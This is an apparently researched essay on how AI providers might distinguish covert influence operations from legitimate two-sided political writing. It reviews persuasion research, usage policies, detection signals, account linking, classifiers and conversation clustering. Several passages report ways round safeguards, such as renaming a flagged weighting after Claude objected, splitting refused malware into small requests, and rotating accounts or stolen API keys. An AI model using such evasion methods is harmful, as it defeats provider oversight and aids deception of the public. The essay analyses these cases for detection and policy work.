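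Some tests of AI models use simulated users. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who talked to the model under test for five turns. The simulated user agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. Half of the simulated users asked for the model's opinion, and the other half only argued. The researchers ran every combination on 38 topics, including abortion, gun rights and Brazilian presidential politics, for a total of 228 conversations and 1,140 replies for each of 13 models. The models ended up agreeing with whichever side the user took at a median rate of 79% when users argued, compared with 50% when users asked directly for an opinion.

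The company running the model that plays the users would see requests to argue for and against legal abortion in the voice of a human user, with growing intensity. It would also see the model's instructions, which explain the whole experiment. The explanation would reassure an investigator, but an operator could paste in the same one.

Even instructions to hide an agenda have a use in research. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested whether outsiders could detect a provider secretly steering its model's opinions. They wrote instructions that made models play believers in various conspiracy theories and let those beliefs shape their answers without mentioning them. They collected answers under these instructions and under neutral ones, converted them into numerical vectors, and measured the average similarity between the two batches. Then they shuffled answers between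 the batches to see how often chance alone would produce a similarity that low. The method classified at least 98 of 100 pairs of instructions correctly for each of three models. A filter that looked for hidden political agendas would have flagged this research, even though its purpose was to help detect such agendas.

### Simulated survey respondents

A simulated respondent is a persona that answers survey questions. The researcher gives the model a demographic profile, such as a 58-year-old woman in Ohio who left school at 18 and votes Republican, and asks it to answer as that person a question such as whether the government should raise tariffs. The researcher repeats this with hundreds or thousands of profiles that match the demographic makeup of the real population, then compares the totals with a survey of real people.

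A study with 1,000 profiles and 20 questions would need 20,000 answers, each in the voice of an invented person and many of them on divisive issues. Both sides appear because the model answers differently for different profiles. The researcher, unlike the debate coach, doesn't choose how many respondents will support the tariff. A filter that counted personas would flag nearly all such studies, though most would get past a filter that looked for an even split.

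*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) reviews the evidence on whether models can simulate human research participants. Several groups proposed and tested the idea in 2023 for experiments in social science, psychology and economics. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated individuals could answer questions much as real people with the same demographic characteristics do. In 2025, however, Khan and colleagues found that small changes to a question's format changed the answers, and that a model that matched a culture's views on some issues didn't reliably match them on others. This dispute is about whether the results are valid, and a provider has no reason to treat a poor research method as deception.

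Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine models human-written arguments for both sides of 107 issues, varied the balance between the sides, and asked each model to pick one. The experiment used no simulated people. All the opposing arguments were in the prompts, and the models only had to name a position. A filter that didn't separate prompts from answers would still find two-sided political content in bulk.

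### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion experiments resemble influence operations more than other research does, because the model's arguments reach real people. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to either talk with a model instructed to argue for the statement or join a control group. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings.

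Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments like this with 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political positions. They listed 15 areas of British politics, such as immigration and healthcare, and had GPT-4o divide each area into six sub-topics and write two liberal and two conservative positions on each sub-topic. This produced 360 positions, about half of the total. Most of the others came from topics on the website of YouGov, a polling company.

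The models sent roughly 640,000 replies in more than 91,000 conversations, which averaged seven turns each. They wrote more than that, because in some conditions the researchers generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment) and sent only the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. With 20 candidates per turn, a seven-turn conversation would need 140 pieces of political persuasion for one participant, more than the debate coach's entire request.

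In one condition that would look especially bad to a provider, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, to use fabricated information. The model made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The researchers needed this condition to find out whether false claims cause persuasion or are only a by-product of making many claims, and the result suggests they are a by-product.

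Making many claims did make the AI more persuasive. Instructions to use facts and evidence increased the effect by 27% over a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The 2026 experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations, also suggest that the amount of material matters. AI models changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, but the advantage over debaters who had practised with the AI disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later.

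Researchers therefore have good reason to ask for long conversations full of evidence, while High Five wrote very short comments. If a provider ranked its users by how persuasive their texts were, the researchers would probably rank above High Five.

Some persuasion experiments argue only one side of each issue. The 2026 experiments did this on ten issues, so they produced a high volume of text without opposing positions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of four companies' models, is harder to classify. Its chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and against raising the US minimum wage to $15. A filter that sorted texts into left and right would find both camps in this study, but one that compared positions on each issue would find only one side.

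Participants in the 2025 experiments gave informed consent, and a university ethics committee approved the research. But a covert experiment on Reddit showed that researchers don't always ask for consent first.

### What a volume threshold would catch

The table's estimates of how many texts the models wrote come from multiplying the published numbers of prompts, repeated answers and conversation turns. They assume one answer to each of Anthropic's prompts.

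| Research | Issues | Prompts or conversations | Texts from the models | Both sides of one issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues, 2025 | 212 | 636,000 prompts per model | 3.18 million per model | Yes |
| Anthropic's paired prompts, 2025, via eWeek | 150 | 2,700 prompts per model | 2,700 per model | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 707 positions | Over 91,000 conversations | About 640,000, plus unused candidates | On many sub-topics |
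| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, first two experiments | 10 | About 7,900 conversations with a persuading AI | About 50,000 | No |
| Nogueira and colleagues, 2026 | 38 | 228 conversations per model | 1,140 per model, plus the simulated users' messages | Yes |

If a provider flagged any account that generated 1,000 political texts, it would catch every study in the table and LKM Company, with its 8,913 articles, but miss Sneer Review's 220 comments on one video. At a threshold of 10,000, it would also miss LKM, while Röttger and colleagues' requests to OpenAI could total more than 300 times the threshold. At 100, it would catch both Sneer Review and the debate coach.

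A provider wouldn't see all of this research. Seven of the eight models in IssueBench have downloadable weights, as do 12 of the 13 in the first of the 2025 persuasion experiments, and the 2026 experiments divided their conversations among models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Studies this large are also rare, and the people who run them usually have an employer that a provider can contact. A very high threshold would therefore raise few false alarms, but most of the accounts it flagged would probably belong to researchers and other bulk users, and it would miss every operation whose volume is known.

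A provider could instead look for a middle range of volume, above ordinary use and below research. That range would include small operations, but also debate squads, teachers, game writers and researchers running pilot studies.

### Providers' own aim of even-handedness

Providers also train their models to present opposed views with equal care. Anthropic says it trains Claude to give different political viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". It says the principle comes from Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have. In Anthropic's April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic also has political reasons to care about these scores. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was drawing attention to its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against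 "woke AI".

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The passage is about requests in general, so it bears only indirectly on political ones. OpenAI has also given "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as its reason for not training models to choose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society.

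These aims conflict with a rule that treats two-sided requests as suspicious. Someone who asks Claude for the case for a tariff and then the case against it is relying on the even-handedness that Anthropic trained it to have. If the second request counted against them, users would be safer asking for only one side. The conflict might not show up in Anthropic's scores, because the bias test puts the opposed prompts in separate conversations. A model could pass the test even if the provider's monitoring system flagged the account that ran it.

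The best reply is that even-handedness is meant to inform the user, and a user who wants to understand tariffs learns little from reading the same argument again in the voice of an invented soybean farmer. Anthropic evidently thinks even-handedness is compatible with preventing misuse, because its usage policy bans deceptive political campaigns and its election tests pair 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. But every request in such a test has a right answer, while the right answer to the debate coach's request depends on where the comments are going.

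This reply is a good argument for paying attention to fake speakers, but it doesn't support a rule about requests for both sides. High Five's fake speakers all took the same side, and a user who asks for plain arguments on both sides isn't asking for fake speakers. The reply also leaves out people who need invented speakers and know they are invented, such as debate students, game players and researchers who simulate surveys.

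Providers have another reason to be even-handed, besides informing the user. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A rule against two-sided requests wouldn't favour either side of the tariff debate, but it would favour users who want only one side over users who want to hear both.

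## How deception differs from arguing both sides

The debate coach and the operator can send a model the same request, so the request for both sides can't be what makes the operation wrong. The obvious answer is that the operator deceives people and the coach doesn't. As an argument about signals, it goes like this:

1. Arguing both sides of an issue is not wrong in itself.
2. An influence operation is wrong because it invents speakers, hides that one organisation is behind them, and publishes their words to people who believe they are real.
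3. A useful signal must therefore bear on the invented speakers, the hidden coordination or the deceived readers.

The argument mostly holds up, though its conclusion about signals is too strong.

### Is arguing both sides ever wrong?

A debater who argues for a tariff and then against it deceives nobody, because everyone present knows that a coin toss decided the sides. Two-sided propaganda published openly is a harder case. A broadcaster might, for example, find the angriest available speaker on each side of every dispute and put them on air every night under its own name. The speakers would all be real and mean what they say, but viewers might still end up hating each other more than readers of a hundred fake accounts would.

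Some evidence suggests that established outlets reach more people than fake accounts do. Anthropic described nine influence operations in 2026 and found the widest real audiences where state media carried the material on FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television. But these cases are a poor test of open propaganda, because the operators also hid things. The operation in the Central African Republic put Russian talking points on a local radio station as if local journalists had written them, and the content took one side.

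The objection shows that two-sided content can do harm without deceiving anyone, but not that the deception is incidental. If the Houston advertisements had said that a company in St Petersburg was organising both the protest and the counter-protest, probably very few people would have come to either.

A ban on openly provoking both sides would also be unworkable for a provider. It would need a limit on how angry political writing may be, and that limit would catch talk shows, satirists and many newspaper columnists. A provider can ban incitement to violence without asking whether the user wants one side or both.

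### What readers are wrong about

People who read a steelworker's comment under a news story may conclude that a tariff saved the commenter's job and that at least one more person supports tariffs. Both conclusions are false if the steelworker doesn't exist. Fifty invented comments on each side also give the false impression that the public is evenly and bitterly split.

Using a pseudonym is different from inventing the steelworker. Readers know that someone who posts as "tariffguy82" has withheld a name, but they use the false facts about the steelworker as evidence.

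Hidden coordination can mislead people even when every speaker is real. Suppose a lobby group pays ten steelworkers to post its talking points and they don't mention the money. Readers will think they are seeing ten independent opinions, when one client is behind all the posts. The deception lies in presenting coordinated messages as independent, not in planning them privately, which every political campaign does.

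Either invented speakers or hidden coordination is enough for an influence operation to mislead readers about who is speaking or how many people independently agree. Posting fake comments completes the deception, but a provider that finds a plan to do so doesn't need to wait until someone has read them before acting.

This fits how OpenAI described the Chinese campaign against data centres. It called the dispute over electricity prices a legitimate debate, but objected to the operators joining it while "hiding who they were and what motivated them". An American with a high electricity bill could post the same comment without doing anything wrong. Anthropic defines influence operations a little more broadly, as efforts to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, "typically" while concealing their origin. Because of the word "typically", an operation that works in the open could also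 count.

### Must a signal bear on the deception?

Strictly speaking, a feature of a request can be a sign of misuse even if there is nothing wrong with the feature itself. If operators usually asked for batches of exactly 50 posts and other people seldom did, the number 50 would be a useful signal.

Signals that bear on deception are still preferable because they are harder to evade and fairer to users. An operator can ask for 40 posts instead, or drop one of the two sides as Storm-2035 did, but would find it much harder to run a covert operation without concealing anything. Users can find out in advance that a provider forbids fake accounts, but someone who asks for the case for and against a tariff has no reason to think they are breaking a rule.

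### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic has the most specific rules. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced a section on deceptive campaigns that combines rules previously scattered across several sections. The new section took effect on 12 November 2026 and applies to both political and commercial deception.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has several rules against deception, and the debate coach breaks none of them. The policy forbids people to "create or operate fake personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" to mislead others about where content comes from, "how widely a view is held, or whether they are interacting with a human". Separate rules against hidden coordination ban concealing who sponsored a message and using "networks of fake or ostensibly independent outlets, websites, or accounts" to disguise a common source. A rule against disinformation also covers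 fake personas, but it exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the new version also drops a ban on personalised campaign targeting, and concludes that the policy now "says more about deception and less about specific business models". The choice of signal also matters more now, because the current version lets Anthropic act if it suspects a violation, while the 2025 version described what it might do if it learned of one.

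OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter. They ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but don't mention invented personas or hidden coordination by name. They are much stricter in one respect, because they also ban political campaigning and lobbying, whether or not anyone is deceived.

OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits "fake testimonials, fake voter letters, fake comments" and other astroturfing, which means disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion. It also prohibits producing honest, signed campaign messages at scale. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason applies even when a campaign deceives nobody, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think deception is the only problem. The restriction covers candidates, parties and ballot measures,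 so comments on a proposed tariff would fall outside it unless they counted as lobbying.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" and impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" without disclosure in order to deceive. The impersonation rule probably doesn't cover an invented steelworker, who isn't a real person. A ban on falsely claiming that a human alone created the content comes closer to applying. Google doesn't mention hidden coordination, though the general ban on deceptive actions could cover it. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

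None of the three companies forbids asking for both sides.

### Features from the published cases

Threat-intelligence reports describe features that might help a provider recognise deception before publication, though some are much more directly related to the deception than others.

The coach and the operator both ask for first-person testimony from invented people, so such a request is weak evidence of misuse by itself. It is stronger evidence when the user also asks for things that would make the invented person look real to strangers, such as a face for the steelworker, which a debate coach doesn't need. Anthropic found operators generating profile photos and writing biographies for reporters who didn't exist. The MEK operation made avatars that looked like average Iranians, gave them Persian voices and hid that they were AI-generated.

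Text formatted for posting suggests that the user plans to publish it. The Kenyan operator had Claude produce posts with hashtags and character counts, sometimes with a button for copying the whole batch. Marketing departments also need this kind of formatting, though most classroom exercises don't.

Instructions to make text look spontaneous come closest to the deception itself when they concern the text's origin and not just its style. Anthropic reports that operators asked Claude to remove the marks of automated writing and to sound "organic", but many people ask for much the same thing when they write a job application. The Kenyan operator went further and asked Claude to hide who was behind the posts by making them look like grassroots commentary instead of a coordinated campaign.

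OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) treats questions about the best posting times as a sign of "calculated amplification tactics". They probably were in that case, but a bakery advertising a new cake asks the same question, because the answer helps both honest and dishonest people reach an audience.

Collecting user profiles can show that an operator is choosing whom to deceive. The MEK operation collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Academics and advertisers also collect profiles, usually for less harmful reasons. OpenAI separately forbids unauthorised profiling of private individuals, and a provider with such a rule may not need to determine whether a user is running an influence operation before acting on the profiling.

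Some operators wrote as Americans while giving instructions in another language, and that mismatch helped to expose them. It can still show when operators hide their location, as some did with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. But it doesn't help to detect domestic operations, such as those in Kenya and Bangladesh, and it would wrongly make suspects of immigrants, translators and debaters who compete in a second language. The mismatch matters only if the user plans to make the false nationality public.

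Internal progress reports can be the best evidence, because operators sometimes describe the deception in them. The user who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert influence operations, according to Bloomberg Government. In the operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, Anthropic found internal reports that described the fake accounts' apparent independence as their "greatest strategic asset". Advertising agencies write progress reports too, but an honest agency has no reason to include a line like that. But a provider sees such a report only if the operator is careless enough to write it with the provider's model.

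No provider has published how often ordinary users show these features, so the scores below are rough judgements about honest users. A "high" score means that the feature would be normal in their work.

| Feature | What it may indicate | Debate coach | Reporter | Researcher | Marketing agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person testimony from invented people | Invented speakers | High, for practice | Low | High, in simulated surveys | Medium, in advertising scripts |
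| Text formatted for posting | Publication | Low | Medium, to promote stories | Medium, for mock posts | High |
| Instructions to look spontaneous | Hidden coordination | Low | Low | Medium, to test detection tools | Low, unless it fakes reviews |
| Questions about posting times | Publication | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Collection of user profiles | Choice of targets | Low | Medium, to trace fake accounts | High | High |
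| Language and nationality don't match | False nationality | Medium, for second-language teams | Medium, for foreign stories | High, in cross-country studies | Medium, for foreign clients |
| Internal progress reports | An organised project | Low | Low | High, for funders | High, for clients |

The coach scores high on only one feature, while the researcher and the agency each score high on four. A provider that only counted features would clear the coach and spend much of its time investigating advertising agencies. It would do better to give more weight to instructions that hide who is behind a message, and to read the progress reports.

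### The Zurich experiment

Some real research deceives people. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from more than thirty accounts, without telling the forum's users or moderators.

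*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the design. The team compared generic comments, comments tailored to the person who had posted the opinion, and comments from a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier replies that had won deltas. For the tailored comments, a model first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The team generated sixteen candidate replies to each post, had a model pick the best in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. It published 1,532 comments this way, which implies about 24,000 drafts.

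The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

The researchers' planned instructions ruled out lying about facts and real events, but told the model "you are allowed to make up a persona". This distinction fails because an invented family history is a false factual claim when it is used in an argument about immigration. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a comment in which the account falsely claimed to have a Hispanic wife and described how her relatives had come to the United States, which of them had received an amnesty, and how they felt about immigration control.

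Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the AI comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. They found an invented identity in 42.9% of the comments, a claim to personal experience in 64.7%, and an appeal to formal credentials in only 3.9%. However, the AI comments relied more on outside sources and less on experience than human replies on the forum did.

More than half of the comments claimed no particular identity. A filter for invented speakers would have found little in one that defended the quality of Costco's chicken, for example, and it deceived readers only because they thought a person had written it. The released data don't show which model or experimental condition produced each comment, so nobody outside the team can check whether the tailored comments contained more fabrication than the others.

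iAfrica reported that, in a draft of the findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often they changed a poster's mind. Willison questioned whether this was a fair comparison of people and machines. The AI could invent any life story that suited the argument, so the experiment may partly have measured how well lying works.

The team told the moderators about the study on 17 March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that researchers could study AI persuasion without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it, and gave the example of OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy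 of the forum's discussions.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, took legal steps against the researchers.

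The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but 404 Media reported that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding. The researchers eventually chose not to publish.

One reader of the Retraction Watch article objected that Reddit users are pseudonymous anyway and that a comment's words persuade people no matter who wrote them. That may be true of the comment about chicken, but the one about the Hispanic wife is persuasive only if she exists.

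By the argument above, the experiment was deceptive, because one team controlled dozens of apparently independent speakers without their readers knowing. It also meets the definition of an influence operation, since the team was trying to change people's opinions while hiding its identity. A provider would have been right to flag the account, even though the users were scientists.

Hackenburg and colleagues' volunteers had consented, but a provider can't tell from the arguments a model writes whether participants have consented. Asking for proof of ethics approval wouldn't be enough either, because the University of Zurich had approved the study whose participants hadn't consented.

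The companies' current policies differ in how they would treat such a project. Anthropic's rules on deceptive campaigns make no exception for research. Google might make one for scientific work, and OpenAI allows some otherwise prohibited uses case by case.

### One template for politics and shopping

In the Kenyan case, GTG-54004, the operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into 50 posts. Anthropic concluded that Claude mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity, since the operator had already chosen the political message. The posts stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, which put the operation in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale.

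The same person used the same template, word for word, to advertise Kenyan shops under the name "Elkins Marketer". In one batch, Claude rewrote a promotional announcement as tweets that appeared to come from ordinary people, with a link in every fifth tweet.

A filter for divisive political content would have caught the posts about electricity tariffs and missed the ones about shops. But if deception is what makes such posts wrong, the topic doesn't matter, and the shop posts were deceptive too. Anthropic lists fake reviews alongside astroturfing in the same rule. The two needn't be equally serious, though. A fake review may lead somebody to waste money on a bad kettle, while fake public support for a minister can mislead voters. A provider could reasonably warn the marketer about the first and ban the account for the second.

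Anthropic says that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to manipulate public discussion. An influencer who posts a paid message under their own name is a real person, so a search for invented speakers would not catch them. The deception would be the undisclosed payment, and the provider might never see evidence of it.

### A novelist's comment section

Suppose a novelist is writing about a village divided over a wind farm. One chapter consists entirely of comments on a local newspaper article, and the novelist asks for 200 comments from 40 villagers on both sides. The comments should look as if real people typed them late at night. Some need usernames, and a few should be from one villager pretending to be several.

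This request is for a large volume of text that argues opposing sides, uses personas and is meant to look spontaneous. It even includes fake accounts. But readers won't be deceived, because they will meet the villagers in a novel, where they expect people to be invented.

Other details of the request might reassure a provider. The villagers reply to one another, hold grudges from earlier chapters and refer to events that happen only in the book. The novelist also has no reason to ask when wind-farm opponents in a real county are online. None of this is conclusive, because an operator could write a plot around the comments as cover.

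The novelist could also later decide to publicise the book by giving the villagers accounts on X without saying that they are fictional. The same comments would then deceive people, but a provider that approved the request would still have made a sensible decision on the evidence it had.

### An agency with rival clients

An advertising agency might work for two opposing parties in the same election. It writes hundreds of posts for each, tailors them to different groups of voters and schedules them for the evening. Every post appears on the account of the party it supports or has that party's name on it.

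This could look worse to a provider than most real influence operations, because it involves a high volume of two-sided political content, formatted for posting and aimed at particular audiences. But voters know which party is speaking to them, while LKM Company's readers didn't know who was behind its fake newsrooms. A provider that looked only at the opposing slants would miss that difference.

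The honest agency could probably use Claude for this work, now that Anthropic has dropped its blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting. It couldn't use ChatGPT to mass-produce the posts, because OpenAI forbids that even when a human reviews each message, but it could ask ChatGPT for help with a speech or slogan that a person would deliver.

The agency might not have told either client about the other. That could be a serious breach of trust, and both might have good reason to sue, but the voters would still know whose messages they were reading.

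## How operations are found across many prompts and accounts

Most of an operator's requests to a model are harmless on their own. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where a prompt could serve innocent work or abuse, depending on context. Its examples were translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. OpenAI says it therefore looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

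In one of its cases from that month, a Russian-speaking developer asked ChatGPT for plainly malicious programs and got refusals, then asked for small pieces of code, such as a clipboard monitor, and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. Fifty comments in favour of a tariff can likewise be part of a larger operation.

Occasionally a user reveals an operation in a single prompt, though providers can't rely on this. The Kenyan operator asked Claude outright to disguise a coordinated campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian romance scam in which a few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

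### What more context adds and what it costs

The least intrusive check examines one prompt and stores nothing. The provider's computers have to process the prompt anyway, so the user loses little privacy. This check could catch someone who asks for 50 comments on each side in a single prompt, but it can't show whether that person is a debate coach.

A whole conversation also includes the earlier requests. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on the politics of their articles. According to Anthropic, when Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scoring. Someone who read only the reworded prompt would have seen an ordinary staff review. The drawback is that long conversations also contain private matters unrelated to the suspicion.

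By reading an account's history, a provider can connect pro-tariff comments written on Monday with anti-tariff comments written on Thursday and a request for fake profile pictures on Friday. If each of LKM Company's prompts asked for a single article, no one prompt would reveal its opposed rewrites, but the account's history might. The provider has to keep weeks of prompts and read them together, including any about the user's divorce or medical tests. Sometimes the extra reading helps the user by showing a legitimate purpose, as when a novelist's account contains thirty earlier chapters about the same village.

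An account may have more than one user, though. Programs connect to a model with an API key, which works like a password, and anyone who steals the key can use it. Anthropic describes a hacker who attacked European political parties and rotated through exposed keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. If an influence operator did this, an account's history might mix fake comments with an insurance company's letters to its customers.

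### Twenty-nine accounts in Bangladesh

In the operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54006, one person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, rotated among 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection, so little of the operation may be visible from any one account. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested false news in fixed batches, each with 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead.

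Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches. Spread evenly over 29 accounts, that would be three or four batches each, or about 114 texts, which is roughly as much as the debate coach wants for one topic. A provider that flagged accounts at 1,000 texts would then have missed all 29, though together they produced more than three times that number.

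This operation supported one party throughout. An operator writing for both sides could use one account for pro-tariff comments and another for anti-tariff comments. Each account would then appear to belong to a committed supporter of one side, and the provider would find the two-sided pattern only after linking the accounts.

Providers link accounts by looking for things they share, such as payment details, phone numbers, internet addresses, working hours or unusual wording. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the 29 accounts, but the indicators it shared with other companies included the scripts and the fixed format of the output. OpenAI noticed that many accounts in a cluster used by Korean-speaking hackers were active in the same short periods. Each account seemed to have one job, such as setting up a VPN server or converting a browser extension, so the work looked like a single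 project only when investigators viewed the accounts together.

Some groups share very little at the account level. The people behind the MEK operation shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. But they used the same AI agent platform, where each workspace had its own memory files, and Anthropic found the same playbook in all of them.

Innocent accounts can look linked too, since a debate league might send the same prompt template to thirty coaches, and everyone at a school may use one internet address. Investigators therefore need several independent links to connect accounts. OpenAI noticed that an X account in the Tech and Tariffs operation had posted images of President Marcos that accounts from Nine—emdash Line had also shared, but it judged the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

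Linking accounts also raises a different privacy problem from reading one suspect's history, because the provider may have to compare details from a great many unrelated accounts to find the few that match. A mistaken link can get someone banned for a stranger's prompts.

### Operators who use several companies

Even a provider that links every account correctly sees only its own service. OpenAI banned the operation it calls A2Z in mid-2024. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that the operation's social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks and then resumed with text that OpenAI's models hadn't written. Some months later, Anthropic described the same operation in a case study and said that it had also banned the operation. Nimmo didn't know where the operators had gone after that.

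Other operators use several companies' models at the same time. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after a ban and used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. The operators used ChatGPT to write scripts and prompts for the videos, so OpenAI saw the plans but did not see the videos being made.

Companies that combine what they know can see more of an operation, but they may have to pass information about a user to a firm that the user has never dealt with. They can reduce the need for this by sharing information that is already public. In the case of LKM Company, Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites and their matching X accounts, which another provider could look for without seeing any of the operator's prompts.

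### Automated classifiers

Providers have too many conversations for people to read, so software has to sort them first. A classifier is a program that assigns text to a category, usually with a score for how well it fits. Developers typically train one on examples people have labelled, test it on separate examples, and choose a score above which the system blocks a request or sends it for review.

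If the coach and the operator send identical prompts, a classifier that reads only the prompt has to give both the same score. It can better distinguish them if it also receives the earlier conversation or facts about the account, but giving it that information reduces users' privacy.

Anthropic says that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing the material all produce signals its systems are trained to detect, though it doesn't list those signals. It also builds new detections from the "behavioral signature" of operations it has banned. In the Kenyan case, a signature might combine batches of exactly 50 tweets with the operator's favourite hashtags. Such a signature would probably be better at catching the same operator again than at finding a new one with different habits.

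Signatures can also go out of date. Nimmo recalled that fake accounts once used computer-generated faces because investigators couldn't trace them with an image search. After studying the pictures for about a week, investigators noticed that the eyes were always in the same position, and one of them built a tool to find these faces automatically. More recently, people online have treated long dashes as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI found a scam network that apparently removed the dashes from its messages.

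### Summaries and clusters

Classifiers look for kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of. To learn what people are doing without having staff read their conversations, Anthropic has a system called Anthropic Insights, which it first described in 2024 under the name Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how it works for research:

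1. The system draws a sample of conversations.
2. Claude reads each one and answers a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on.
3. The system groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
4. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
5. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

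Anthropic ran the system on about 250,000 conversations each for research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project but couldn't identify any users.

A provider could use such a system to learn how often people ask for both sides of an issue and what they seem to want the text for. It would be much less useful for finding one operator. The Kenyan operator used a single account over several sessions, and a random sample might include none of them. If it included some, the system would either drop them because the group was too small or put them in a large cluster about writing political tweets. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will protect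 privacy better but also make small operations harder to find.

The research pilot also left out business customers and anyone who connected through the API, which the Bangladeshi operator's program used. Claude answers the questions separately for each conversation, so a pro-tariff article and an anti-tariff article from the same account could end up in different clusters.

Anthropic warns that the descriptions can overstate harm. Claude is instructed that clusters clearly describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. If asked what deception each user was planning, it would probably describe the debate coach's request as deceptive. Anthropic recommends giving Claude an explicit "nothing notable" option, or running a separate classifier first and clustering only the conversations it flags.

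These privacy protections apply to research. The appendix's privacy analysis doesn't cover Anthropic's internal use of the system, and banning an operator requires identifying their account.

### Human investigation

A team of analysts, investigators and security engineers at OpenAI uses both the company's own technology and traditional methods. An investigation usually starts from a flagged account or an outside lead. The published cases suggest that investigators then read what the user requested, search the public internet for the resulting text and images, and look for other accounts and websites connected to what they find.

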